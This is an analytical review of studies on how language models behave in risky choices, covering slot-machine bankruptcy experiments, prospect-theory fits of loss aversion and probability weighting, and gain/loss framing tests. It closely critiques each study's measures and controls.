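A gambler who keeps playing to win back lost money is also responding to a sunk cost. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six models play a slot machine, each starting with $100. The models, which included GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, were fairly small or are now old. The machine paid three times the stake 30% of the time, so each dollar bet lost 10 cents on average, and a player maximising expected value would not bet at all.

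In one version every bet was $10, and in the other the model chose how much to bet, from $5 to $100. In the paper's 2026 revision, 0% to 3.1% of fixed-bet games ended in bankruptcy, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 72% of variable-bet games.

Lee and colleagues measure loss chasing by how much the bet, as a share of the balance, rises after a loss. It rose by 58% on average with variable bets and by 10% with fixed ones. This measure exaggerates loss chasing. A player who loses $10 of $100 and bets $10 again goes from betting 10% of the balance to 11.1%, a rise of 11% without any chasing. The measure also counts every fall as zero, so random variation pushes it up. A player who picked $10 or $20 by coin flip each time, with a roughly constant balance, would score 25%. Lee and colleagues therefore describe it as a measure of exposure to risk after a loss, not purely of larger bets.

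The study's controls give clearer evidence. Variable bets can be larger than fixed ones, which alone could cause more bankruptcies, so the researchers set the same maximum bet for both versions. The model always bet that maximum in the fixed version and could bet any amount up to it in the variable version. Averaged over three models, the bankruptcy rate was still 7 to 45 percentage points higher with variable bets. The gap narrowed but remained when the researchers compared games with the same total amount staked. They then gave Llama 3.1 8B one additional freedom at a time.

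| Betting rule | Bankrupt | Bet again after a first loss | Average bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every bet is $70 | 2% | 18% | $67.80 |
| Model picks one bet size, up to $70, and keeps it | 5% | 45% | $36.60 |
| Model picks a new bet each round, up to $70 | 85% | 100% | $30.90 |
| Model picks a new bet each round, up to $100 | 80% | 100% | $31.10 |

The model went bankrupt most often under the rules that led it to bet least per round. It lost its money by continuing to play, for about 16 rounds on average under the third rule. One reason may be that continuing seemed to risk little money. After losing $70 under the first rule, a player can continue only by betting the remaining $30 at once, while under the third rule a small bet is enough.

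The models' written reasons are less informative. In a keyword count, five of the six models mentioned recovering losses more often when bets were variable. But in one of the paper's examples, GPT-4.1-mini warns that raising bets to recover losses could use up its funds.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether ignorance of the odds or imitation of examples could explain the bankruptcies. Telling the models that the game had a negative expected value, and that stopping at once was best, cut bankruptcies with variable bets from 32% to 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only from 82% to 47% for Llama 3.1 8B. Replacing a cautious example game in the prompt with one that had rising bets made a clear difference in only one of six comparisons among the three commercial models. This is some evidence that the models weren't imitating the example, though they may be more likely to copy their own earlier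 play.

The bankruptcy rate also depended heavily on the rest of the prompt. Across four of the models, when bets were variable, it rose from 11.5% with the plainest prompt to 59.0% with one that contained all five additions, which included a request to set a target and a hint about hidden patterns. In a related investment game, asking models to set their own goal raised the rate from about 19% to 36%. After its balance fell to $70, GPT-4o-mini wrote that it needed to recover its loss and would aim for $100. The model seems to have kept its starting balance as its reference point, but the prompt had also told it to choose a target and follow it.

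None of these controls shows that earlier losses cause the continued betting. Testing that would require comparing a model's choices at the same balance with and without an earlier net loss. For example, one group of runs could fall from $100 to $55, while another starts at $55 and has an equally long record in which wins and losses cancel out. If the model kept playing equally often in both groups, it would be poor at leaving a losing game, but it would not be chasing losses.

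## Fitting prospect theory to choices between gambles

Whether a model chases losses depends partly on how heavily it weighs losses relative to gains, represented by λ in prospect theory. The theory's usual parameter values describe people, so researchers estimate a model's own values by giving it many pairs of gambles and finding the parameters that best reproduce its choices.

Binz and Schulz (2023) tested GPT-3 for individual biases using gambles and vignettes from psychology. Jia and colleagues (2024) fitted prospect theory's parameters to the choices of commercial chat models. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) fitted utility functions and concluded that language models behaved neither entirely like people nor entirely like expected-value maximisers. The models tested in these studies are now obsolete, but later studies follow much the same procedure.

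### From a list of gambles to three numbers

*Prospect Theory Fails for LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026) uses 35 pairs of gambles that Tanaka, Camerer and Nguyen designed for a survey of households in Vietnam. Each pair has a safer option, K, and a riskier one, U.

| List | Pairs | Option K | Option U | Mainly informs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 30% chance of $40, otherwise $10 | 10% chance of a prize that rises from $68 to $1,700, otherwise $5 | σ and γ |
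| 2 | 14 | 90% chance of $40, otherwise $30 | 70% chance of a prize that rises from $54 to $130, otherwise $5 | σ and γ |
| 3 | 7 | Even chance of winning $1–25 or losing $4–8 | Even chance of winning $30 or losing $11–21 | λ |

In list 1, K is worth $19 on average. An expected-value maximiser switches to U when the prize reaches $150, which makes U worth $19.50 on average. A chooser who switches later may have a low σ, which gives the extra dollars little weight, or a high γ, which gives a 10% chance too little weight. List 2 uses large probabilities, which helps to distinguish a low σ from a high γ.

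Loss aversion comes from list 3. In its second pair, K is an even chance of winning or losing $4, and U is an even chance of winning $30 or losing $21. All the probabilities are equal, so their weights cancel, and the options are equally attractive when

λ = (30^σ − 4^σ) / (21^σ − 4^σ).

With σ = 0.6, this tipping point is 1.38, and anyone with a higher λ should pick K. In the first pair, the tipping point is 0.20. A perfectly consistent chooser therefore gives the same seven answers whether λ is 0.25 or 1.35. The list works well for loss-averse people, but it barely distinguishes someone who weighs gains and losses equally from someone who weighs losses a quarter as much as gains.

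*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) uses a simpler estimate of λ, which assumes that value rises in proportion to money. The gain is always $6. If a model accepts a possible loss of $4 but rejects one of $5, λ is the average of 6/4 and 6/5, or 1.35.

Wang and colleagues asked each model every question 256 times, which gives 8,960 choices over the 35 pairs. They calculated the value u of each option from σ, λ and γ and turned the difference into a predicted choice rate:

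P(K) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[u(K) − u(U)])).

If the model picked K in k_i of the 256 runs of pair i, the log-likelihood of its answers is

log L = Σ [k_i ln P_i + (256 − k_i) ln(1 − P_i)].

A program searches for the values of σ, λ and γ that maximize this sum. These values, called the maximum-likelihood estimates, make the observed answers most probable.

For Qwen2.5-32B, the search gave σ = 0.598 and γ = 0.867. With these values, K in list 1 is worth 5.60, while U is worth 4.86 when the prize is $150 and 6.18 when it is $300. The formula therefore predicts that the model picks K 68% of the time at $150 and 36% of the time at $300. It predicts a switch from K to U at about $230, compared with $145 for the maximiser.

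*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a different fitting method. It finds the certain payment that a model treats as equal in value to each gamble, then fits the theory's parameters to those payments by least squares.

### Two tests of fit

The search always returns three numbers, even for a model that answers at random, so Wang and colleagues ran two checks. McFadden's pseudo-R² compares the fitted theory with a guess of 50% for every pair:

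R² = 1 − log L(theory) / log L(guess).

R² is 0 if the theory does no better than guessing and approaches 1 if it predicts every answer with near certainty. The mean absolute error is the average gap between predicted and observed choice rates. Wang and colleagues required an R² of at least 0.10 and a mean absolute error of at most 0.20.

| Chooser | σ | λ | γ | Error | R² | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
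| People in Vietnam | 0.670 | 2.630 | 0.685 | – | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.585 | 0.010 | 0.753 | 0.332 | 0.092 | No |
| Mistral-7B | 0.534 | 0.570 | 0.577 | 0.155 | 0.132 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.429 | 0.010 | 3.645 | 0.047 | 0.116 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.503 | 1.909 | 0.896 | 0.257 | 0.067 | No |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.598 | 1.213 | 0.867 | 0.161 | 0.225 | Yes |

All five models have a λ below the human value of 2.63, but their values differ greatly. The two values of 0.010 are probably the lowest the search allowed. Taken literally, they would mean that losses have almost no effect on these two models' choices.

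Passing both tests doesn't make a model's parameters meaningful. Qwen2.5-7B has the smallest error of the five, but its γ of 3.645 implies that it treats an even chance as a 13% chance and a 10% chance as almost zero. Its R² is also low given how closely the theory predicts its choices, probably because those choices were often split between the two options. If a model picked K 70% of the time in every pair, a theory that predicted exactly 70% would have an R² of only 0.12.

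Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models fit prospect theory better, and they recommend using models with at least 14 billion parameters when building the theory into a decision system. However, their 14-billion-parameter model fails both tests.

Part of the poor fit may come from the choice formula, which has no decisiveness parameter (β). In the first pair of list 1, K is worth $19 on average and U $11.30, but with Qwen2.5-32B's parameters the formula predicts that the model picks K only 85% of the time. If a model picked K every time, the search could match that only by changing σ, λ or γ, so these would partly measure how consistently the model answers. The fit also depends on the currency unit, because writing the amounts in cents would multiply every difference in value by about 16 at σ = 0.6 and make all the predicted choices far more certain.

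The order of the options within each prompt could also affect the results. Wang and colleagues shuffled the 35 pairs, but their template always puts U first, and they do not describe swapping the options. A model that tends to choose the first option, as many conversational models do, would appear risk-seeking and only weakly loss-averse.

The prompts told these five models not to reason, and an eight-token limit left them no room to do so. Wang and colleagues wanted quick, intuitive answers like those economists ask of human participants, and they acknowledge that this may limit the models' performance. Their estimates therefore describe how small models released in 2024 or earlier answer without reasoning. A model that can multiply $40 by 0.3 before it answers may behave very differently.

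### Replacing the numbers with phrases

People often give the odds in words. Wang and colleagues tested whether a model's fitted parameters stay the same when phrases such as "highly likely" replace percentages.

The first step was to find out which percentage each phrase stood for. Seven models, the five above plus GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose between a stated chance of winning $100 and a chance described by a phrase. The stated chance went from 5% to 95% in steps of 10 points. The reading of a phrase is the stated chance at which the model picks each option half the time, estimated by drawing a straight line between the two nearest results. For example, if a model picks the stated chance in 100 of 256 runs at 55% and in 160 at 65%, the line reaches 128, half the runs, at 59.7%. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash could reason before choosing but were told not to calculate expected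 values.

| Phrase | People | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly likely | 90% | 56% | 68% | 67% | 55% | 95% | 71% | 61% |
| Likely | 80% | 42% | 58% | 5% | 42% | 65% | 50% | 46% |
| Possible | 60% | 36% | 52% | 5% | 38% | 55% | 4% | 4% |
| Uncertain | 50% | 35% | 48% | 36% | 29% | 3% | 4% | 3% |
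| Unlikely | 25% | 33% | 38% | 20% | 19% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

The human figures come from earlier work by Belem and colleagues, who asked people about the phrases in a different way. Most of the models' readings are lower, and some are extremely low. The straight-line method gives a reading of 2.5% when a model always prefers the stated chance, even when it is only 5%, so the 3% entries mean little more than "below 5%".

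Gemini 2.5 Flash probably does not take "possible" to mean a 4% chance. It may instead prefer stated odds to vague ones, as people often do, and the test cannot separate that preference from the meaning of the phrase. The estimates for Qwen2.5-7B make even less sense, since they put "likely" far below "unlikely". In a pilot with longer phrases, the same model preferred a 15% chance of $100 to a prize it was "extremely certain" to win.

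Wang and colleagues then replaced the probabilities in the 35 pairs with the phrases. They chose two phrases for each pair of probabilities and rescaled the two readings to add up to 100%. For Llama-3.1-8B, they replaced 30% and 70% with "likely" and "almost certain", which have readings of 41.8% and 87.9% that rescale to 32% and 68%.

The match is much worse for the 10% chances. The same calculation gives 26% for Llama-3.1-8B, 22% for Mistral-7B and 32% for Qwen2.5-32B, whose phrase for a 10% chance was "somewhat likely". Wang and colleagues used the rescaled probabilities in the new fits, but these three models were no longer choosing between equivalent gambles. Some descriptions are also contradictory, because a gamble that pays either $40 or $10 cannot be "likely" to pay $40 and "almost certain" to pay $10.

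The four versions had phrases in option K, option U or both. The table compares the original estimates with the range across those versions.

| Model | σ, numbers | σ, phrases | λ, numbers | λ, phrases | γ, numbers | γ, phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 | 0.46–0.61 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.75–1.48 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.38–0.57 | 0.57 | 0.01–2.26 | 0.58 | 0.54–1.41 |
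| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.43 | 0.01–0.34 | 0.01 | 4.00 | 3.65 | 0.99–1.16 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.50 | 0.41–0.59 | 1.91 | 1.92–2.85 | 0.90 | 0.93–1.74 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.60 | 0.56–0.65 | 1.21 | 0.95–2.01 | 0.87 | 0.61–0.81 |

Curvature stays fairly stable in every model except Qwen2.5-7B, while loss aversion and probability weighting vary a lot. For three models, γ rises from below 1 to well above 1 in some versions, which would mean they switch from overweighting small probabilities to underweighting them. Qwen2.5-7B's λ goes from 0.01 to 4.00, apparently the full search range.

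Results from one of the four versions suggest that λ was never well determined. This version used phrases only in option K of lists 1 and 2, where every outcome is a gain and λ has no role. List 3 kept its numbers, yet Mistral-7B's λ fell from 0.57 to 0.01 while its σ and γ barely changed. The prompts included some of the model's earlier decisions, so its answers to list 3 may have changed too. For Qwen2.5-7B, σ fell to 0.01 in this version, which makes $1 and $1,000 worth nearly the same. The 95% interval for its λ was wide, from 0.01 to 4.00.

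Even whether prospect theory fits a model's choices depends on how the options are worded. When both options use phrases, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B pass the two tests they failed when the options used numbers, but Qwen2.5-32B fails both.

A fitted λ is therefore unlikely to be a lasting trait of a model. For Qwen2.5-32B, the estimate was 1.21 with percentages (95% interval 1.13 to 1.30) and 2.01 with phrases in option U. The interval is narrow because it covers only random variation in answers to the same prompts and assumes that the theory and the choice formula are correct. The odds changed along with the wording, so it is unclear how much of the shift comes from the wording itself.

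### Two portraits of the same 360 people

Ge and colleagues, who tested 20 models and 360 people on three pairs of gambles, added the missing decisiveness parameter:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[u(A) − u(B)])).

Each of their gambles involves only gains or only losses. When all the outcomes are losses, λ multiplies the value of both options, so u(A) − u(B) = λ × D, where D is the difference without loss aversion. The choice rate then depends only on β × λ × D, so these choices cannot separate β from λ. For example, β = 1 and λ = 4 give the same choice rates as β = 4 and λ = 1.

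The gambles with only gains don't involve λ, so they can provide an estimate of β. Dividing β × λ by that estimate gives a value for λ. But this value only measures how much more reliably someone picks the better of two losses than the better of two gains. It can't measure how much a loss weighs against a gain, because the chooser never had to trade one for the other.

Ge and colleagues therefore preferred a version without λ, with separate decisiveness parameters (β) for gains and losses. For these gambles the two versions are mathematically equivalent, since the new β for gains equals the old β and the new β for losses equals the old β × λ. Even so, the two versions gave very different results for the human answers to gambles with stated odds.

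| Version | σ | γ | Decisiveness, gains | Decisiveness, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One β, with λ = 66 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 32 |
| Separate β for gains and losses | 0.87 | 0.79 | 96 | 0.01 |
| β fixed at 1, with λ = 4.42 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 1 | 4.42 |

In the top row, people are extremely averse to risk, distort probabilities severely and respond much more strongly to differences between losses than to differences between gains. In the middle row, their curvature and probability weighting are close to those of most of the models, but they choose between losses almost at random. Both versions have an average squared error of 0.004, so the fit gives little reason to prefer either.

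Ge and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the confusion between λ and β. The limits of the search probably contributed, since they did not let λ go below 0.01 and the middle row would need a λ of about 0.0001. They also had very little data to estimate the parameters, because the participants answered six questions with stated odds and each version with a free β has four parameters. In the preferred version, the 95% interval is 0.32 to 3.59 for human σ and 0.01 to 2.21 for γ.

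Models that always choose the same way are hard to fit for another reason. Ge and colleagues report σ = 0.87 for GPT-5.1, but their 95% interval is 1.28 to 1.35, which does not contain the estimate. GPT-5.1 nearly always took the option with the higher expected value, and several parameter settings reproduce those choices almost equally well: a σ of 0.87 or 1.33, each with a suitable γ, or the expected-value maximiser's σ = γ = 1. Repeating the same questions more often would not help, because the answers would be the same.

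Researchers who study people have similar difficulties. One test is to simulate choosers with known parameters and see whether the fit recovers them. *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters* describes such a test by Nilsson, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers, in which λ was hard to recover because it was hard to separate from the curvature for losses.

Gambles that mix gains and losses only partly solve the problem. According to *Acceptance of Mixed Gambles Is Sensitive to the Range of Gains*, someone who rejects most of these gambles may be loss-averse or may just tend to say no, and it is hard to tell which from the fit. Language models may also have such biases. In *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026), the best-fitting version of prospect theory had extra terms for a tendency to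 take or avoid gambles regardless of their value.

### Nine models weighing gains against losses

In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) avoided several of these problems. They gave nine models 90 choices each between a gamble and a sure option, with amounts from £0.20 to £12, and repeated this 30 times with different gambles. A third of the gambles offered an even chance of winning one amount or losing another, with £0 as the sure option. The researchers estimated λ from these gambles alone, fitted decisiveness separately and varied which option came first. They did not forbid the models to reason or calculate.

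| Model | λ | R² |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.03 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.03 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.04 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.05 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.08 | 0.73 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.08 | 0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.19 | 0.46 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.59 | −0.13 |

The R² values cover all 90 choices and compare the theory's predictions with a baseline that always predicts each model's average rate of gambling, so they can be negative and are not comparable with those of Wang and colleagues. Prospect theory fits worst for the two models with the lowest and highest λ. The other seven models have λ between 1.03 and 1.19, which is close to no loss aversion.

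Part of λ's small excess over 1 may come from how models break ties. When the gamble and the sure option had the same expected value, most models gambled only 11–38% of the time. In a second task about buying shares, in some sets of runs, models followed expected value almost perfectly and turned down every gamble whose gain equalled its loss. Any λ slightly above 1 reproduces that pattern. Marks and Vollberg therefore do not interpret λ when the fitted theory predicts at least 98% of a model's choices.

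The study mainly aimed to compare the models' choices with their reported feelings. The models rated how a win or loss would feel, from −50 to +50. When they rated one amount at a time, the fitted curves had exponents between 0.01 and 0.37, far below the 0.88 usually given for human choices, so a small win got nearly the same rating as a large one. For eight of the nine models, the fitted scale was also larger for gains than for losses, the opposite of loss aversion. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, rated wins of £6–12 at about +50 and losses of the same size at about −25.

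This pattern largely disappeared when two of the models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, rated all 40 amounts in one prompt. Their exponents rose from 0.16–0.20 to 0.87–0.98, so the ratings became nearly proportional to the money. GPT-5 nano no longer had a larger scale for gains, and Kimi K2.5 had a slightly larger scale for losses instead. The answer format also changed, from single answers to a numbered list, but the ratings became more proportional even when the models answered one question at a time with their earlier ratings in context. The curvature of a model's reported feelings therefore depends on what else is in the prompt, even though σ was the most stable parameter in the choices that Wang and colleagues studied.

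There is little evidence that the reported feelings drive the choices. When Marks and Vollberg predicted choices from each run's own ratings, the predictions were in most cases worse than those based on the amounts of money. The main exception was Kimi K2.5 with its earlier ratings in the prompt, and even there prospect theory predicted choices slightly better once they fitted it to each run separately. A gamble always presents two outcomes together, which may be why choices resemble the ratings that models give when they can compare amounts.

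### Why one range is so much wider

Wang and colleagues' estimates of λ run from 0.01 to 4.00, and Marks and Vollberg's from 0.88 to 1.59. Part of the difference comes from Wang and colleagues' use of phrases to state some odds, since Marks and Vollberg used only numbers. With numbers, Wang and colleagues' estimates run from 0.01 to 1.91. The two 0.01 values lie at the edge of the search range, and Qwen2.5-14B's 1.91 comes from a fit that failed both tests. Of the remaining two estimates, Qwen2.5-32B's 1.21 is within Marks and Vollberg's range and Mistral-7B's 0.57 is below it. With phrases, some estimates fall outside that range even when the fit passes both tests, such as 2.19 and 2.53 for Qwen2.5-14B.

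Several features of Wang and colleagues' study could explain the remaining gap. They used smaller and mostly older models, did not let them reason, fixed their decisiveness and relied on seven mixed pairs, which provide little information about λ near 1. No experiment has changed these features one at a time. Loss aversion was also absent in models other than Marks and Vollberg's nine. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found a λ of about 1 in reasoning versions of Qwen3, using even-chance gambles that mixed gains and losses.

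It is less certain how far this sets models apart from people, because human estimates vary too. Wang and colleagues compare their models with a human figure of 2.63, while Marks and Vollberg use 2.25 and a meta-analytic average of 1.96. *Acceptance of Mixed Gambles Is Sensitive to the Range of Gains* notes that human estimates can fall to 1 or below, depending on the range of gains and losses participants see. A fair comparison would give people and models the same mixed gambles, but neither Wang and colleagues nor Marks and Vollberg tested people on theirs.

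## Gain and loss wording in stated problems

A framing test changes only how a problem's outcomes are described. In one version, the model reads how many lives or dollars each option will save, and in the other, how many each option will lose. When Ge and colleagues put the word "Lose" in front of their gambles, they changed the outcomes as well as the wording. Bose measured the framing gap, which is the rate of choosing the certain option under gain wording minus the rate under loss wording. The gap was 50 percentage points for the people who answered the Asian disease problem in 1981.

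A gap between answers to the two versions suggests inconsistency only if both versions convey the same facts. "200 people will be saved" does not say what happens to the other 400. In *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, DeKay and Dou (2024) combined 18 descriptions of the options into 81 variants of the test and tested them on two samples of 906 and 521 people. The results depended heavily on whether the descriptions gave only the good news, only the bad news or both, so incomplete descriptions explain part of the human effect. They do not explain all of it, because a considerable framing effect remained in the balanced design. DeKay replicated the findings in 2026 with 1,697 people.

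The same question applies to models, and the experiments on them differ a lot in how closely their two versions match.

### A coach, a chief executive and a head of state

Payne (2025) tested GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude 4 with and without extended thinking on a set of stories, each ending in a choice between three options. The first was worth 0.5 points for certain, the second had a 50% chance of 1 point, and the third had a 25% chance of 2 points. All three are worth 0.5 points on average, so an expected-value maximiser has no reason to prefer any of them.

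Payne's framing score measures how much riskier a model's choices become under loss wording. A score near 2 means the model switched from the safest option under gain wording to the riskiest under loss wording, and a negative score means it took more risk under gain wording. The last column gives the share of answers in which the model calculated expected values, according to two models that Payne used to classify the explanations.

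| Story | Framing score | Calculated expected values |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 1.40 (Gemini) to 1.84 (GPT-4o) | 47–51% |
| Company merger | 0.08 (o3, Claude 4), −0.20 (GPT-4o), −0.24 (Claude 4 with thinking) | 71–72% |
| Career change | Negative for all five, e.g. −0.37 (GPT-4o) and −0.52 (Gemini) | 80% |
| Disputes over islands and a border | Positive for all five | 26–35% |
| Dispute over a trade route | −0.08 (GPT-4o), −0.36 (Gemini), positive for the others | 20–23% |

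The championship result is by far the largest, but it is not clearly a framing effect because the two versions describe different situations. In the gain version, the game is tied with two minutes left, while in the loss version, the team is 15 points behind. A coach who is 15 points behind late in a game gains little from a certain half point, so taking risks is ordinary good strategy. GPT-4o's stated reason for choosing the riskiest option was roughly the same.

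The career story has a similar problem. In the loss version, the reader's industry is shrinking and laying people off, which is a good reason to accept a guaranteed job. In the gain version, the reader is looking for a way to advance and is in a better position to join a startup. All five models were more cautious in the loss version, the opposite of what prospect theory predicts, but they may just have been giving sensible career advice.

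The international disputes are closer to a real framing test. Both versions describe the same crisis, in which a rival state has occupied disputed territory or restricted trade, but the loss version calls it a threat and the gain version calls it an opportunity. The effects were smaller here, and the highest score was 0.64, from a Claude model. Models almost never chose the riskiest option, escalation (once in more than 700 decisions in English), whereas they chose the riskiest play in 85.6% of decisions when the team was behind.

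Even these stories differ from the classic Asian disease problem, whose loss version states how many people will die under each option. Payne's loss versions state how much territory each option will secure, or how much decline it will prevent, so the options still sound like gains. The gain and loss versions differ mainly in their introductions. The scores therefore reflect how a model responds to a threatening situation more than how it responds to a description of losses.

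### Taking the story away

Payne then removed the story and gave GPT-4o and o3 the same three options in mathematical notation. The loss version set the starting state below a reference point of zero, and the gain version set it at zero. When the models were free to call the options equal, o3 did so in all 200 runs and GPT-4o in 196. When they had to pick one, both took the certain option in every valid run of both versions. The framing effect had disappeared, but the models still preferred certainty when the options were otherwise tied. In one explanation, o3 called the risk-free option "a natural tie-breaker". Marks and Vollberg found a weaker form of this preference when their gambles and sure options had equal expected values.

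Payne concludes that the models' biases are tied to language, since the same models reason without error when notation replaces the story. But the notation also defined the value of each outcome as V(Δ) = Δ, where Δ is the change from the starting state, and the task was to choose the action with the highest expected value of V. That definition makes the chooser indifferent to risk, and the three options are exactly equal. A model could still have broken the tie differently in the two versions, but neither model did. The stories didn't specify how to value risk, so the models had to supply their own attitude toward it.

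Two further conditions would separate these changes. One would keep the story but tell the model to maximise expected points. If the effect vanished, the instruction would be enough to explain Payne's result. The other would drop the story without telling the model how to weigh risk. If the effect vanished there, the story would matter.

Calculating the expected values does not settle the choice in the stories either. In the military stories, o3 calculated them correctly about 85% of the time. In two examples it found that the three options had equal expected values, but it chose to send forces in one and to negotiate in the other. When the expected values are equal, the choice has to depend on something else, such as deterrence or the risk to allies, and the story contains many such considerations.

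Payne hypothesizes that models acquire these attitudes to risk from the language they learn. People write differently about a losing team, a merger and a border crisis, and a model that learns those patterns also learns how boldly people act in each setting. Payne's championship and career stories produced opposite effects, so Payne argues that the models are not just repeating the textbook finding that people gamble when facing losses. That rule would push every story in the same direction.

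That is a good argument against one simple kind of memorisation, but it supports the hypothesis less strongly, because models that judged each situation on its merits would also take more risk when far behind and less in a shrinking industry. A French translation of the border dispute gives somewhat better evidence, since the facts stayed the same. In French, the models chose to escalate in 6.4% of decisions under loss wording and 3.3% under gain wording, but they almost never did in English. So the language of the prompt seems to affect how much risk models accept. However, this is only one story in one translation, and a direct test would have to vary the training data.

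### Six models that could read more before choosing

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, stayed much closer to the original problem. They wrote a gain version and a loss version of each of four scenarios, about an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. Each scenario puts either $600,000 or 600 people, units or hectares at risk. One option keeps a third for certain, and the other is a gamble that keeps either everything or nothing.

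They also tested whether more information would reduce the effect. Before choosing, a model could open some of seven cards, each comparing the two options under a title such as Cost, Timing or Worst case. The limit was two, three or four cards, depending on the condition, and another condition had no cards. All six models answered without reasoning first. The table shows the framing gap in percentage points, from 120 runs under each wording.

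| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 3 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | **4** |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | **2** | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Without cards, every model showed a large effect in the human direction. With cards, the gap was smaller in 17 of 18 cases, but only the two gaps in bold met Chandramouli and Gernand's threshold, which required the whole 95% interval to lie between −10 and +10 points. Ten were still "swayed", meaning that the gap was at least 10 points and its interval excluded zero. The other six were inconclusive.

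The six inconclusive gaps were all between 5 and 10 points. They are not evidence of a large remaining effect, but there was too much random variation to rule one out. When Chandramouli and Gernand added two paraphrases of four of the eight versions, which doubled the number of runs, 6 of the 18 gaps were within the threshold. That analysis also gave the four paraphrased versions three times as much weight as the others, so the two analyses differ in more than precision.

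### Why the cards make the result hard to read

Most of the cards gave reasons to avoid the gamble, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that models rely less on wording when they know more. In the outbreak scenario, the safe programme works immediately and has mild side effects, while the gamble takes about two weeks to work and has unknown side effects. Only the Benefits card favoured the gamble. The models mostly opened the Worst case and Reliability cards, which repeat how likely the gamble is to fail and how bad that would be.

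Information like this can shrink the gap without making a model less sensitive to wording. Suppose d, the model's score for the safe option minus its score for the gamble, is 3 under gain wording and −0.4 under loss wording. At temperature 1, the model then picks the safe option 95% and 40% of the time, a gap of 55 points. If the cards add 3 to d under both wordings, the rates become 99.8% and 93%, and the gap falls to 7 points, although the wording still changes d by 3.4. The gap shrinks because the model was already choosing the safe option nearly every time under gain wording, so the cards could raise that rate only slightly, while the rate under loss wording had much more room to rise.

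Something like this seems to have happened with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across all versions of the scenarios, its gap fell from 30 points without cards to 8 points with up to four cards. But in a regression on the same runs, the effect of loss wording was −2.1 on the log-odds scale in both conditions, so loss wording divided the odds of a safe choice by about eight. The effect of wording was also significant in the other models at every card limit, except for Qwen3 with two cards.

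The Benefits card describes what each option keeps and the Worst case card describes what it loses, so a model that opened both saw the outcomes in both wordings. The cards also added a step, because the models had to choose cards before answering, and this change of format may explain part of the drop. Cards balanced between the two options would remove the push towards safety. Adding a condition in which the model chose cards that contained no useful information would show the effect of the format.

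The cards did not simply push models towards safety. Under loss wording, GPT-4o-mini chose the safe option 60% of the time when it could open up to two cards, but only 34% when it could open up to four. One possible reason is that it opened the Benefits card more often, in 41% of runs at the lower limit and 86% at the higher one. But GPT-4.1 also opened that card more often, rising from 12% to 82%, and became more cautious, so the card cannot be the whole explanation.

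Most of the remaining effect in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from a single prompt, the outbreak in which "400 people will die for certain". With cards, these two models chose the safe option in 73% and 66% of runs on this prompt, compared with at least 96% in every other scenario. Without the outbreak, their gaps were 3 points or less. The scenario closely resembles the Asian disease problem, so the models may have been following a familiar text. They may also have reacted to the mention of deaths, which the gain version leaves out. The introduction says only that the outbreak will "affect" 600 people, so a reader could take "200 people are saved" to mean that the others fall ill and recover, in which case the two versions describe different outcomes.

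Without cards, paraphrasing the original scenarios also changed the gap, by 7 to 50 points depending on the model.

Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the four original scenarios to 198 students. Students who opened at most one card chose the safe option 69% of the time in the gain scenarios and 49% in the loss scenarios. That gap of about 19 points is smaller than any of the models' gaps without cards. However, it is not a reliable human baseline, because the students always saw the outbreak and fund scenarios first, worded as gains, and then the storm and wildfire scenarios, worded as losses. The difference could therefore come from the topic or the order.

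### Advice about a single action

People who ask a model for advice often describe one thing they are thinking of doing, and rarely a choice between a sure thing and a gamble. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, wrote 240 single-action cases about health, money, careers and legal disputes. In one, the user is thinking of putting $8,000 of $20,000 in savings into a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance of a good financial result, and the loss version gives a 40% chance of not getting one. Seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

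Each case had four versions with different probabilities of success, from 20% to 80%. That gave 6,644 complete groups, each containing one model's answers to one case at one probability. The recommendation changed between gain and loss wording in 2,153 of them (32.41%). Only 42 of those changes were between "yes" and "no", and the other 2,111 were to or from "uncertain".

| Gain wording | Loss wording | Groups |
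|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | No | 1,301 |
| Yes | Uncertain | 681 |
| All other changes | | 171 |

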